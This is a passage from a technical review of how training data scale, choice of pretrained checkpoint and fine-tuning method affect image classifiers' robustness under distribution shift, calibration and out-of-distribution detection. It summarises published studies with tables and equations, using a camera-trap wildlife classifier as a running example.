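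The team then varied the amount of data directly by training models on random subsets of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of its images, and separately on 500, 250 or 125 of its 1,000 classes. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged. These experiments only shrank a single dataset, so they don't test the effect of adding data from new sources. Taori and colleagues also suggest that size might matter only beyond the scale of ImageNet.

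In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) pretrained networks on between 1 million and 13 million images from ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1k and tested them on a range of shifted datasets. Going from 1 million images and 112,000 training steps to 13 million images and 1.12 million steps cut the error on shifted data by 20–30%, which would take an error rate of 40% to about 30%.

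That figure combines more data with ten times as much training, but the team trained a model for every pairing of dataset size and training length. They report that more data helped at any fixed length. The longest training helped only when the network trained on all 13 million images. On smaller subsets it did worse than a run of 457,000 steps, probably because the network overfitted. Larger networks gained more from the extra data than smaller ones did.

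Djolonga and colleagues concluded that scaling up data and models improves shifted accuracy much more than ID accuracy. This is compatible with Taori's subset experiments, although the two results seem to conflict. Suppose that, for a set of models, the logit of shifted accuracy is always the logit of ID accuracy minus 1. A model on this line with an ID accuracy of 80% has a shifted accuracy of 59.5%. If more data raises its ID accuracy to 84%, its shifted accuracy rises to 65.9%. Shifted accuracy has risen by 6.4 points and ID accuracy by only 4, but the model is still on the line, so its effective robustness is still zero.

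To see what the networks had learned, Djolonga and colleagues also pasted cut-out objects onto plain backgrounds and varied their position, size and rotation. With more pretraining data, accuracy varied less as each of these changed. For instance, the networks lost less accuracy when the object was near the edge of the picture. This greater consistency is a plausible reason why they performed better on new photographs, where objects are often off-centre or small. The team left the effect on uncertainty for future work.

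### Which images made CLIP robust

CLIP, a training method that OpenAI introduced in 2021, brought much larger gains. It trains a network to match images from the web with their captions, and the network can then classify a new image by finding the class name that fits it best. OpenAI trained its models on 400 million image–caption pairs, and they lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most models trained on ImageNet. The quantity of data, its variety or the use of language might explain the smaller drop.

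*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* uses experiments to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one set of models on the captions and another on the class labels. Both sets followed about the same line, so learning from language added no robustness when the images were the same.

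In a second experiment, they replaced the images. They pretrained a network on 15 million Flickr images without text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted data. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million images with their captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. The source of the images therefore explains most of the gain, at least at this scale, which is far below that of OpenAI's models.

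*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP models trained on data from six sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit, Shutterstock and general web pages. No source was best on every distribution shift. Shutterstock images gave the highest accuracy on sketches, and Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

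Mixing two data sources gave intermediate robustness rather than combining the sources' strengths. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from the web collection LAION. The line for these models lay between the lines for models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images produced almost the same line as the smaller mixture, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly between those of the two sources. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on a different source, also gave intermediate robustness.

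So "more diverse data" is too vague as advice. A new source helps if it covers the shift in question better than the existing data does, but it can reduce robustness to another shift if it displaces more useful images. This concern applies less directly to a developer adding labelled images from new cameras to a camera-trap dataset, because those images will often resemble the ones the classifier will see in use. Nguyen and colleagues tested models much smaller than current ones, and they measured only accuracy, not calibration or OOD detection.

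### ImageNet-1k compared with ImageNet-21k

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated 326 publicly available image classifiers on nine dimensions of quality: accuracy, three kinds of robustness, calibration error, balance between classes, reliance on objects instead of backgrounds, reliance on shape instead of texture, and number of parameters. Their robustness scores are ratios to ordinary accuracy.

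To isolate the effect of the training set, they compared networks available in both an ImageNet-1k and an ImageNet-21k version. Fourteen pairs were convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, and sixteen were transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. The averages were:

| Property | CNNs, 1k | CNNs, 21k | Transformers, 1k | Transformers, 21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
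| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to changed domains | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Robustness to corruptions | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0026 | 0.0046 | 0.0027 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

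The clearest improvement was in calibration error, which fell by more than 40% in both groups. Both differences were significant at p < 0.05. The only other difference significant at that level was the rise in the transformers' accuracy. Hesse and colleagues also mark differences with p-values up to 0.2, but about three of the sixteen comparisons would be expected to reach that level by chance even if the training set made no difference. The fall in the transformers' adversarial robustness is one of these weaker results, so it justifies further testing but is not firm evidence of a loss. The CNNs' gain in corruption robustness had a p-value above 0.2.

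The calibration errors look tiny because the team combined ECE with a second measure that averages over all 1,000 classes, most of which get a probability near zero for any given image. An ECE of 0.05 and a value of 0.0005 on the second measure would combine to 0.005, so a score of 0.0048 doesn't mean that confidence was within half a percentage point of accuracy. The team also measured calibration only on ordinary ImageNet images, so the improvement may not carry over to shifted ones.

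The changed domains were art and other renditions, sketches, stylized images, edge drawings and silhouettes. Multiplying the average ratios by average accuracy gives a rough estimate of accuracy on these images. This estimate rose from 49% to 58% for transformers, but only from 49% to 50% for CNNs. Hesse and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, so some of the transformers' gain may be what one would expect from any more accurate model.

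They call this form of shift robustness "OOD robustness", but they did not measure OOD detection, because the result depends on the choice of detector and the best detector might vary from network to network. For transformers, moving to ImageNet-21k therefore appears to improve two of the three properties needed for a joint improvement, while its effect on the third, OOD detection, is unknown.

### Other ways of using more images

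Labels are expensive, so most very large training sets have none, or only captions. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from the images themselves, for instance by filling in missing patches. Semi-supervised training combines labelled and unlabelled images. Hesse and colleagues compared models trained in these ways with ordinary supervised counterparts, and did the same for adversarial training and for vision-language models such as CLIP. Each cell below gives the supervised average first:

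| Training | Accuracy | Robustness to changed domains | Robustness to corruptions | Adversarial robustness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Self-supervised, then linear probing | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.0047 → 0.0029 |
| Semi-supervised | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.0048 → 0.0059 |
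| Adversarial | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
| Vision-language | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

How a developer adapts a pretrained model can matter as much as the data it was trained on. Self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning the whole network did best overall. It improved accuracy, robustness to changed domains, class balance and object focus, while calibration was slightly but not significantly worse. Linear probing, which trains only a new final layer on top of the frozen network, improved calibration but reduced accuracy, adversarial robustness and object focus.

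The models in these comparisons differ in more than the amount of training data. Hesse and colleagues suggest that self-supervised models do well partly because their pretraining sets are usually larger, but extra images are not always necessary. They combined the nine dimensions into a score, QUBA, based on how many standard deviations a model lies above or below the average. The top five models all used self-supervised or semi-supervised training, and two of them, both from the Hiera family, were trained only on ImageNet-1k. However, Hiera's calibration error was 0.0130, nearly three times that of typical supervised models.

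Adversarial training raised the ratio for changed domains from 0.60 to 0.63, but accuracy on those images fell from about 49% to 47%.

Vision-language models are the strongest evidence that larger datasets don't improve every reliability property. They were about as accurate on the changed domains as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, yet their calibration error was almost eight times that of their supervised counterparts. These models were not fine-tuned on ImageNet, which may account for some of the difference.

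Hesse and colleagues also argue that language contributes to robustness, since vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on changed domains, ahead of other models with large training sets. The earlier CLIP experiments conflict with this, and they are stronger evidence on this point because they held the images fixed. In the 2025 ranking, the one model in the top 15 without language learned from 142 million images, while several of the others used about 2 billion.

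### Changing only the amount

A clean test of data scale would change only the number of training examples, then measure accuracy under distribution shift, calibration and OOD detection on the same models. Such experiments are hard to find, but recent studies cover parts of the question.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a text classifier that sorts messages by topic, urgency and similar questions. They used between 143 and 2,818 labelled examples, all written by a language model, and tested on 1,065 new messages from the same source:

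| Training examples | 143 | 281 | 564 | 987 | 1,413 | 2,108 | 2,818 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 74.3 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 84.8 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| ECE (%) | 6.7 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

Accuracy rose by more than 12 points, but calibration was no better at the end than at the start. One reason may be that every run already used a tenth of its examples for a form of temperature scaling. Most sizes had only one run, so the ups and downs in ECE could be noise.

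A second experiment helps explain how data and calibration are connected. In the main runs, the model made four passes through its training set, so it received 12 updates with 143 examples and 160 with all 2,818. When Khan and Misri gave the smallest set as many updates as the full one, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, while ECE tripled from 6.7% to 20.6%. After a network has learned to label its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, and it reaches this stage sooner with fewer examples. More data can therefore protect calibration during long training, even if it does little when training stops early.

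Label quality also mattered. Replacing 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing the same share with the answer that the model most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Both changes made the model underconfident. A developer who gets more examples by accepting less careful labels may lose some of the benefit, particularly if annotators keep confusing the same two classes, such as two species of antelope.

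Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, varied the training set more widely and measured uncertainty directly. They trained image classifiers on 25% to 100% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and obtained several predictions for each test image, for instance from separately trained networks. Part of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement among these predictions. In most experiments, disagreement shrank with the number of training examples $N$ as a power law:

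$$U(N) \propto N^{\gamma}, \quad \gamma < 0$$

If $\gamma$ were −0.5, four times as much data would halve the disagreement. The pattern also held on corrupted versions of the test images. The exponent $\gamma$ varied unpredictably with the training set-up, and with one optimizer, disagreement grew as data was added. When the team fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, uncertainty stayed flat regardless of the amount of task data. They suspect that the model's huge pretraining set had already reduced this uncertainty as far as possible.

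If a model becomes more certain about blurred photographs faster than it becomes accurate on them, its calibration gets worse even though its uncertainty has fallen. OOD detection requires uncertainty to stay higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but the corrupted images were all of familiar classes. The study's main results therefore don't show how calibration or OOD detection changes.

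The most direct evidence on detecting unfamiliar inputs comes from an older paper, *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022), which reports results for a network trained at 20 training set sizes, from 100 to 60,000 examples. With more data, prediction error fell and the network's uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly. But the unfamiliar inputs were ImageNet photographs and test images with heavy speckled noise, which are much easier to detect than a new species of antelope.

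More data reliably raises accuracy, but accuracy can't stand in for the missing measurements. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 OOD detectors on 56 versions of one network, all trained on ImageNet-1k but with different methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard model, about 76%, and then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. A more accurate model can therefore be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though the study does not show that more data would have this effect, because the training data never changed.

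Larger pretraining sets also make OOD detection harder to test. Krumpl and colleagues used only models trained on ImageNet-1k so that none had already seen the images meant to be unfamiliar. ImageNet-21k has 21,841 categories, which probably include many of the classes researchers use to test OOD detection. A model that learned to recognize antelopes in pretraining may more easily separate them from the species on an ecologist's list. That is useful in practice, but the result would not predict how the classifier handles an animal missing from both the pretraining data and the list.

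The claim that data scale improves all three properties therefore combines findings from different models, tasks and kinds of data. It may be true of large pretraining sets, but it isn't safe to assume the same of extra labels for a particular task. A camera-trap team could test this on its own data by increasing the number of cameras while holding the number of photographs and training updates fixed, then increasing the number of photographs from each camera while holding the cameras fixed. It could measure accuracy and ECE on unseen cameras, and AUROC on species left out of both pretraining and training, to decide whether to pay for more cameras or more photographs.

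## Choosing a large pretrained checkpoint

A camera-trap team can also start from a different pretrained checkpoint without collecting new photographs. Larger checkpoints with more pretraining data usually give higher accuracy under distribution shift, and some give much better OOD detection. Researchers disagree more about how these checkpoints affect calibration, largely because their studies have compared different kinds of models on different data.

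### Why pretrained features might help

Most of a network's layers turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the final layer turns the embedding into logits. Pretraining supplies the layers that compute the embedding, which could help each reliability property for a different reason.

A network that learns about ocelots from a few hundred daytime photographs may rely on colours that are missing from infrared images. A network pretrained on millions of varied images has learned from cats in many kinds of light, so its embedding of an ocelot may change less from camera to camera, which would improve shift robustness.

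Pretraining could improve calibration because a pretrained network needs fewer passes through the task's data, so it is less likely to become overconfident when that dataset is small.

OOD detection depends on where a network embeds unfamiliar inputs relative to familiar ones. A network trained only to tell ocelots from antelopes may embed a porcupine among the antelopes, because it never needed features that separate porcupines from antelopes. Pretraining on thousands of categories teaches the network many more distinguishing features, so it is more likely to embed the porcupine away from both ocelots and antelopes.

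### An early test of several properties

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, were responding to evidence that networks trained from scratch could match the accuracy of pretrained ones if they trained for long enough. They suspected that accuracy alone hid other benefits. They pretrained networks on a low-resolution version of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and on Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes, which they removed from the pretraining set). The calibration error below is a version of ECE, and the AUROC is an average over several sets of unfamiliar images, with the maximum softmax probability as the score:

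| Task | Calibration error (%), from scratch | Calibration error (%), pretrained | AUROC (%), from scratch | AUROC (%), pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 69.4 | 83.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 | 71.8 | 73.9 |

Calibration error fell by more than half on all three tasks. The choice of pretraining images made little difference on CIFAR-10, where photographs of places helped almost as much as ImageNet. The length of training may have mattered more. The pretrained networks trained on the task for 10 or 20 epochs and the others for 100, and Khan and Misri found that extra updates on a small dataset can triple ECE. Pretraining makes short training possible, since a network with random initial weights would still be inaccurate after 10 epochs. But a developer who fine-tunes for much longer may lose some of the gain in calibration.

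The improvement in OOD detection is less convincing, because much of it comes from artificial noise. For CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 48.8% to 96.5% on one kind of noise and from 52.3% to 98.8% on another. The average over the other six sets of unfamiliar images rose only from 75.7% to 78.3%. On CIFAR-10, the closest of these sets to the training data, AUROC fell from 75.5% to 75.3%.

On Tiny ImageNet, pretraining lowered detection for four of the eight sets:

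| Unfamiliar images | AUROC (%), from scratch | AUROC (%), pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial blobs | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| Places365 (photographs of places) | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 73.2 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet-21k classes outside ImageNet-1k | 72.7 | 71.7 |

The whole average gain on this task comes from Gaussian noise, where AUROC rose from 49.4% to 67.4%. Without Gaussian noise, the average AUROC is 75.0% for models trained from scratch and 74.8% for pretrained models.

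The study tested robustness to deliberate attacks, wrong training labels and rare classes, so these tests don't show what happens under natural shifts. The result for rare classes is still relevant to ecologists. On the most unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, pretraining cut the error rate from 23.7% to 8.0%.

### Detecting classes close to the training set

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) provides stronger evidence on near-OOD detection. Fort et al. fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100 and tested whether the networks could detect images from CIFAR-10. A Vision Transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21k and combined with a small convolutional network reached an AUROC of 96%, compared with about 85% for the best previously published result.

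That result used a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class. One computes the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how embeddings vary around their class means. An input $x$ with embedding $f(x)$ gets the score

$$s(x) = -\min_c \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

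A higher score means the input is more familiar. The inverse covariance gives more weight to distance in directions where familiar images vary little. For example, an antelope's embedding may vary a lot with pose but hardly at all with horn shape, so an animal with unusual horns would get a low score.

The networks in the comparison all had the same pretraining set, but they differed widely in how well they detected unfamiliar images:

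| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | AUROC (%), Mahalanobis | AUROC (%), maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller convolutional network (BiT) | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| Larger convolutional network (BiT) | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| ViT | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| ViT with a convolutional first stage | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| MLP-Mixer, neither convolutional nor a transformer | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |

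The larger BiT network was slightly more accurate than the plain ViT, but its AUROC was more than 5 points lower with the Mahalanobis score and 8 points lower with the softmax score. So neither the size of the pretraining set nor task accuracy reliably predicts OOD detection. Fort and colleagues suggest architecture explains the difference. Labels during pretraining also seem to help. A ViT pretrained without labels reached an AUROC of 88.8%, while one pretrained with labels reached about 93%, even when the team stopped its fine-tuning early so that the two had similar accuracy.

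The task may be easier than it looks, because ImageNet-21k almost certainly includes the "unfamiliar" classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. An experiment on bacterial DNA partly avoids this problem. Its familiar classes were ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, and its unfamiliar classes were 60 groups discovered after 2016, none of which were in the pretraining data. A pretrained transformer reached an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network without pretraining, so the gain may partly reflect the change in architecture.

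A team that can guess which unfamiliar classes will appear can do better still. When the researchers gave the final layer one labelled image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, AUROC rose to 98.7%. An ecologist could do the same with a few photographs of species that live near the study area but aren't on the label list.

### Larger checkpoints under distribution shift

Neither study measured accuracy on naturally shifted data. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) measured it for 100 checkpoints with 3 million to 600 million parameters. Most had been pretrained on 1.4 million to 14 million labelled ImageNet images. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint on several sources of images and tested it on a source left out of training. In the PACS dataset, for example, a model fine-tuned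 on cartoons, photographs and sketches had to label paintings. The experiments took more than 120,000 hours of GPU time.

For comparison, the team used published results for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with ordinary training and with the best of many methods designed for such shifts. Accuracy on the unseen source was:

| Dataset | ResNet-50, ordinary training (%) | ResNet-50, best special method (%) | Large ViT, ordinary training (%) |
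|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| OfficeHome | 62.7 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
| DomainNet | 58.4 | 59.5 | 77.8 |
| VLCS | 76.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 |

The special methods added at most 2 points, while a better checkpoint added between 6 and 25. The ViTs were larger and had also learned from more images, so this table doesn't separate the effects of size and data, but other comparisons do. Within most architectures, larger networks made fewer errors and had a lower ECE on the unseen source. Versions of the same ConvNeXt or ViT network usually did better on both measures when they were pretrained on more data. Naganuma and colleagues saw similar trends on TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, when they held out one location.

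The trends have exceptions. On PACS, replacing ResNet-50 with the larger ResNet-152 raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.2% in repeated runs with one fixed learning rate. On VLCS, the two models scored almost the same, at 73.9% and 73.7%. VLCS contains only photographs, drawn from different collections, while the other three datasets mix photographs with drawings or paintings, so the benefit of a larger checkpoint may depend on how the test images differ from the training images.

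High accuracy on ImageNet is also an imperfect guide. EfficientNets, whose designers used an automated search to maximize accuracy, did worse after fine-tuning than their ImageNet scores suggested. One updated training recipe raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 81.2%, but networks trained with this or related recipes often did worse on the unseen sources than networks trained with the original recipes. This weakness did not appear on shifted versions of ImageNet, so a good published score on those tests does not rule it out.

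Naganuma and colleagues found that self-supervised pretraining gave lower accuracy under distribution shift than supervised pretraining, whereas Hesse and colleagues found that self-supervised models did best overall. The results may differ because Hesse and colleagues tested self-supervised models after fine-tuning them on ImageNet, while Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned theirs directly on much smaller tasks.

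### Which failures pretraining repairs

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) explain the uneven gains by arguing that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to conditions missing from its training data but does not stop it from relying on misleading patterns within that data.

They first show this for logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and each adjustment is a combination of the training inputs. It therefore cannot change the weights in a direction in which the training inputs have no component. If the inputs all lie in a subspace $W$ and the training loss has a minimum, the final weights are

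$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The term $w^*_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on the training data. The other term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to every training input, which training does not change.

Suppose a model scores a photograph for "ocelot" using two features, spots and infrared light. Every training photograph was taken in daylight, so the infrared feature is always 0 and training never changes its weight. Training might give spots a weight of 3 whatever the starting point. If the infrared weight started at −4 by chance, a spotted animal photographed in infrared scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the model rejects it. If pretraining had set that weight near 0, the score would be about 3. The two models give identical scores on daytime photographs.

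Fine-tuning a deep network also changes its features, so the theorem does not apply directly. The team therefore tested the idea on altered versions of ImageNet. In one, half the training images of each class had a colour tint specific to that class, while tints in the test images were random. In another, classes that were rare in training were common in the test. Neither shift introduced new kinds of images, and pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to them. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness in two other tests, which used tints or upside-down images that never appeared in training.

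Results were similar on natural shifts. Across 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.8 points, although the largest model had a billion parameters and had learned from 2 billion captioned images. Some of the same models gained far more on sketches. The original CLIP models, which OpenAI did not fine-tune on ImageNet, did much better on ImageNetV2, so fine-tuning may have removed some robustness. The team also separated out the sketches that looked most like ImageNet images. Pretraining helped mainly on the other sketches, as expected from their argument.

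If the camera-trap classifier's training set has no infrared photographs, classifying them requires extrapolation. Treating a stream as a sign of an ocelot is a shortcut that comes from bias in the data, and a larger checkpoint may not remove it. This distinction between extrapolation and bias is a rule of thumb. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that in language tasks, pretrained models sometimes overcome a shortcut because they learn more from the few examples that contradict it.

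They also found that a developer can treat the two problems separately. On the FMoW satellite images, they combined pretraining with retraining only the final layer on equal numbers of images from each region. The two steps fixed mostly different errors, and combining them gave the highest effective robustness.

Another experiment used photographs of celebrities, in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men were blond. A model fine-tuned on the full collection did badly on blond men. The team then built a set of 64 images, half of them photographs of women and half copies of those photographs with the hair colour changed. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint on this set gave more effective robustness than fine-tuning on the full collection, even though the set contained no men. Models trained from scratch needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy. With a good checkpoint, a small balanced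 dataset can therefore improve robustness more than a large biased one. The study measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether the same holds for calibration or OOD detection.

### Newer models with too little confidence

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer networks with three older ones on ordinary ImageNet images. The newer networks were ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and the transformers BEiT and EVA. They were more accurate but worse calibrated, because their confidence was too low, whereas the early concern about modern networks was overconfidence. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT had 81.8% and 0.038.

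Temperature scaling removed most of this error, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021. This reversed their ranking. An underconfident model can have a high ECE that is very easy to correct.

The newer models became better calibrated under distribution shift. On ImageNetV2 their ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older models rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. The contrast was similar on images with increasingly severe artificial corruption. Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident model but can improve that of an underconfident one. If a model's accuracy falls from 86% to 76% and its average confidence from 77% to 71%, the gap narrows from 9 points to 5, although the model now makes many more mistakes. Part of the newer models' improvement therefore comes from their accuracy falling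 toward confidence levels that had been too low.

Recalibrating a model on familiar images can undo this. On the two most severe levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports a milder failure on satellite images with heavy cloud, where a temperature fitted on clear images left one model's ECE at about 0.40. Even after recalibration, the newer ImageNet models had lower ECE under severe shift than the older ones.

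The ranking was different on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans, in datasets of 780 to 109,309 images. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers, ViT and BEiT, on all four datasets. When they corrupted the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including the newer ones. They conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet probably comes from training, especially extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than from architecture.

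They did not test which part of the training caused the low confidence, but label smoothing is one plausible cause. Pretraining alone cannot explain the gap between ConvNeXt and the ViT, because both were pretrained on about 14 million ImageNet images.

### Does pretraining improve calibration?

The studies seem to give conflicting answers, but they compared different things:

| Study | What changed | Test images | Effect on calibration |
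|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Pretraining instead of training from scratch | Familiar | Error fell by more than half |
| Hesse and colleagues | ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k | Familiar | Error fell by more than 40% |
| *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* | 1.3 million to 300 million pretraining images | Familiar | No consistent change |
| Naganuma and colleagues | Larger networks or pretraining sets | Shifted | ECE usually fell |
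| Hekler and colleagues | Newer instead of older networks | Both | Worse on familiar images, better on shifted ones |

Hendrycks and colleagues compared networks with and without pretraining on tasks with at most about 100,000 training images, where overfitting is a serious risk. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, every network had some pretraining or a full ImageNet training set, so there was less overfitting to prevent. Both results can be true, because starting from a checkpoint helps calibration on a small task, while adding more images to an already large pretraining set may not.

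The disagreement with Hesse and colleagues is harder to explain, because both studies varied the pretraining set and tested on ordinary ImageNet images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested one family of convolutional networks, BiT. After temperature scaling, one network's ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 with successively larger pretraining sets. Hesse and colleagues compared thirty pairs of networks from many families without temperature scaling. Some of the improvement they found may be a change in average confidence that temperature scaling would also produce, and the networks in a pair may also have had different training recipes. The BiT experiment is better controlled but covers fewer kinds of network.

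Results on shifted images agree better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* also found that larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated under shift, which fits both later studies. One reason is that higher accuracy reduces overconfidence when confidence stays the same, so the gains in shifted accuracy and calibration are both real but partly overlap. For example, if average confidence on images from a new camera stays at 90% and a better checkpoint raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, overconfidence falls from 10 percentage points to 4.

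Pretraining usually improves calibration compared with training from scratch on a small dataset, and larger checkpoints usually improve calibration under distribution shift. On familiar images, the training recipe can affect calibration more than the amount of pretraining does. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) provides a more direct test by comparing models trained from scratch with fine-tuned ones under realistic shifts, using 420 models.

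### What to check when picking a checkpoint

None of the studies above measured accuracy under distribution shift, calibration and OOD detection on the same checkpoints. Corso and colleagues measured all three, but only with far-OOD inputs. A developer therefore can't find one checkpoint with published results on all three that also cover near-OOD inputs, and has to compare a few candidates.

A reasonable shortlist would contain the largest checkpoints the team can run, from at least two architectures, since transformers did better at detecting CIFAR-10 images and convolutional networks did better on medical scans. The training details of each checkpoint are worth reading because a recipe tuned to raise ImageNet accuracy may transfer poorly, and label smoothing may make the model underconfident. The team would also need to check whether the pretraining data overlap with the test data. Naganuma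 and colleagues left checkpoints trained on billions of web images out of their main comparison because those images might include their test data.

The team can then fine-tune the candidates on the same photographs at the same resolution, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Naganuma and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar validation images was a good enough guide for choosing such settings, provided it was high. For the final comparison, the team should measure ECE on images from unseen cameras, both before and after temperature scaling. They should also check whether confidence is too high or too low, because a correction fitted on familiar cameras could make an underconfident model overconfident on new ones. For OOD detection, both the Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax probability are worth testing on species left out of both pretraining and fine-tuning.

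Sorting the remaining errors by cause also helps. If the classifier handles infrared photographs but still misses ocelots away from streams, a larger checkpoint is unlikely to help much, and the team would do better to label a few dozen photographs from dry ridges.

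## Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Ordinary fine-tuning adapts a checkpoint well to familiar data but often loses some of the robustness gained in pretraining. Several procedures that need little extra compute keep much of that robustness, and some also raise ID accuracy. There is far less evidence on whether they preserve calibration and OOD detection.

### How fine-tuning disturbs pretrained features

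A checkpoint's final layer produces logits for its pretraining categories, so developers usually replace it with a new layer that has one output for each label in the task. The new layer starts with random or zero weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this can damage the layers beneath it:

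1. The new layer's predictions are mostly wrong, so the early updates are large.
2. Training updates every layer at once, so the earlier layers change to suit a final layer that is still poor.
3. These updates change the embeddings of inputs that resemble the training data more than the embeddings of other inputs.
4. The final layer ends up matched to the changed embeddings, so it does worse on inputs whose embeddings changed less.

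They prove this for a network with two linear layers, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ computes the embedding and $v$ is the final layer. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct outputs, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

The term in brackets is the error, which is large when the final layer is bad. As with logistic regression, training doesn't change how $B$ maps a direction perpendicular to all the training inputs.

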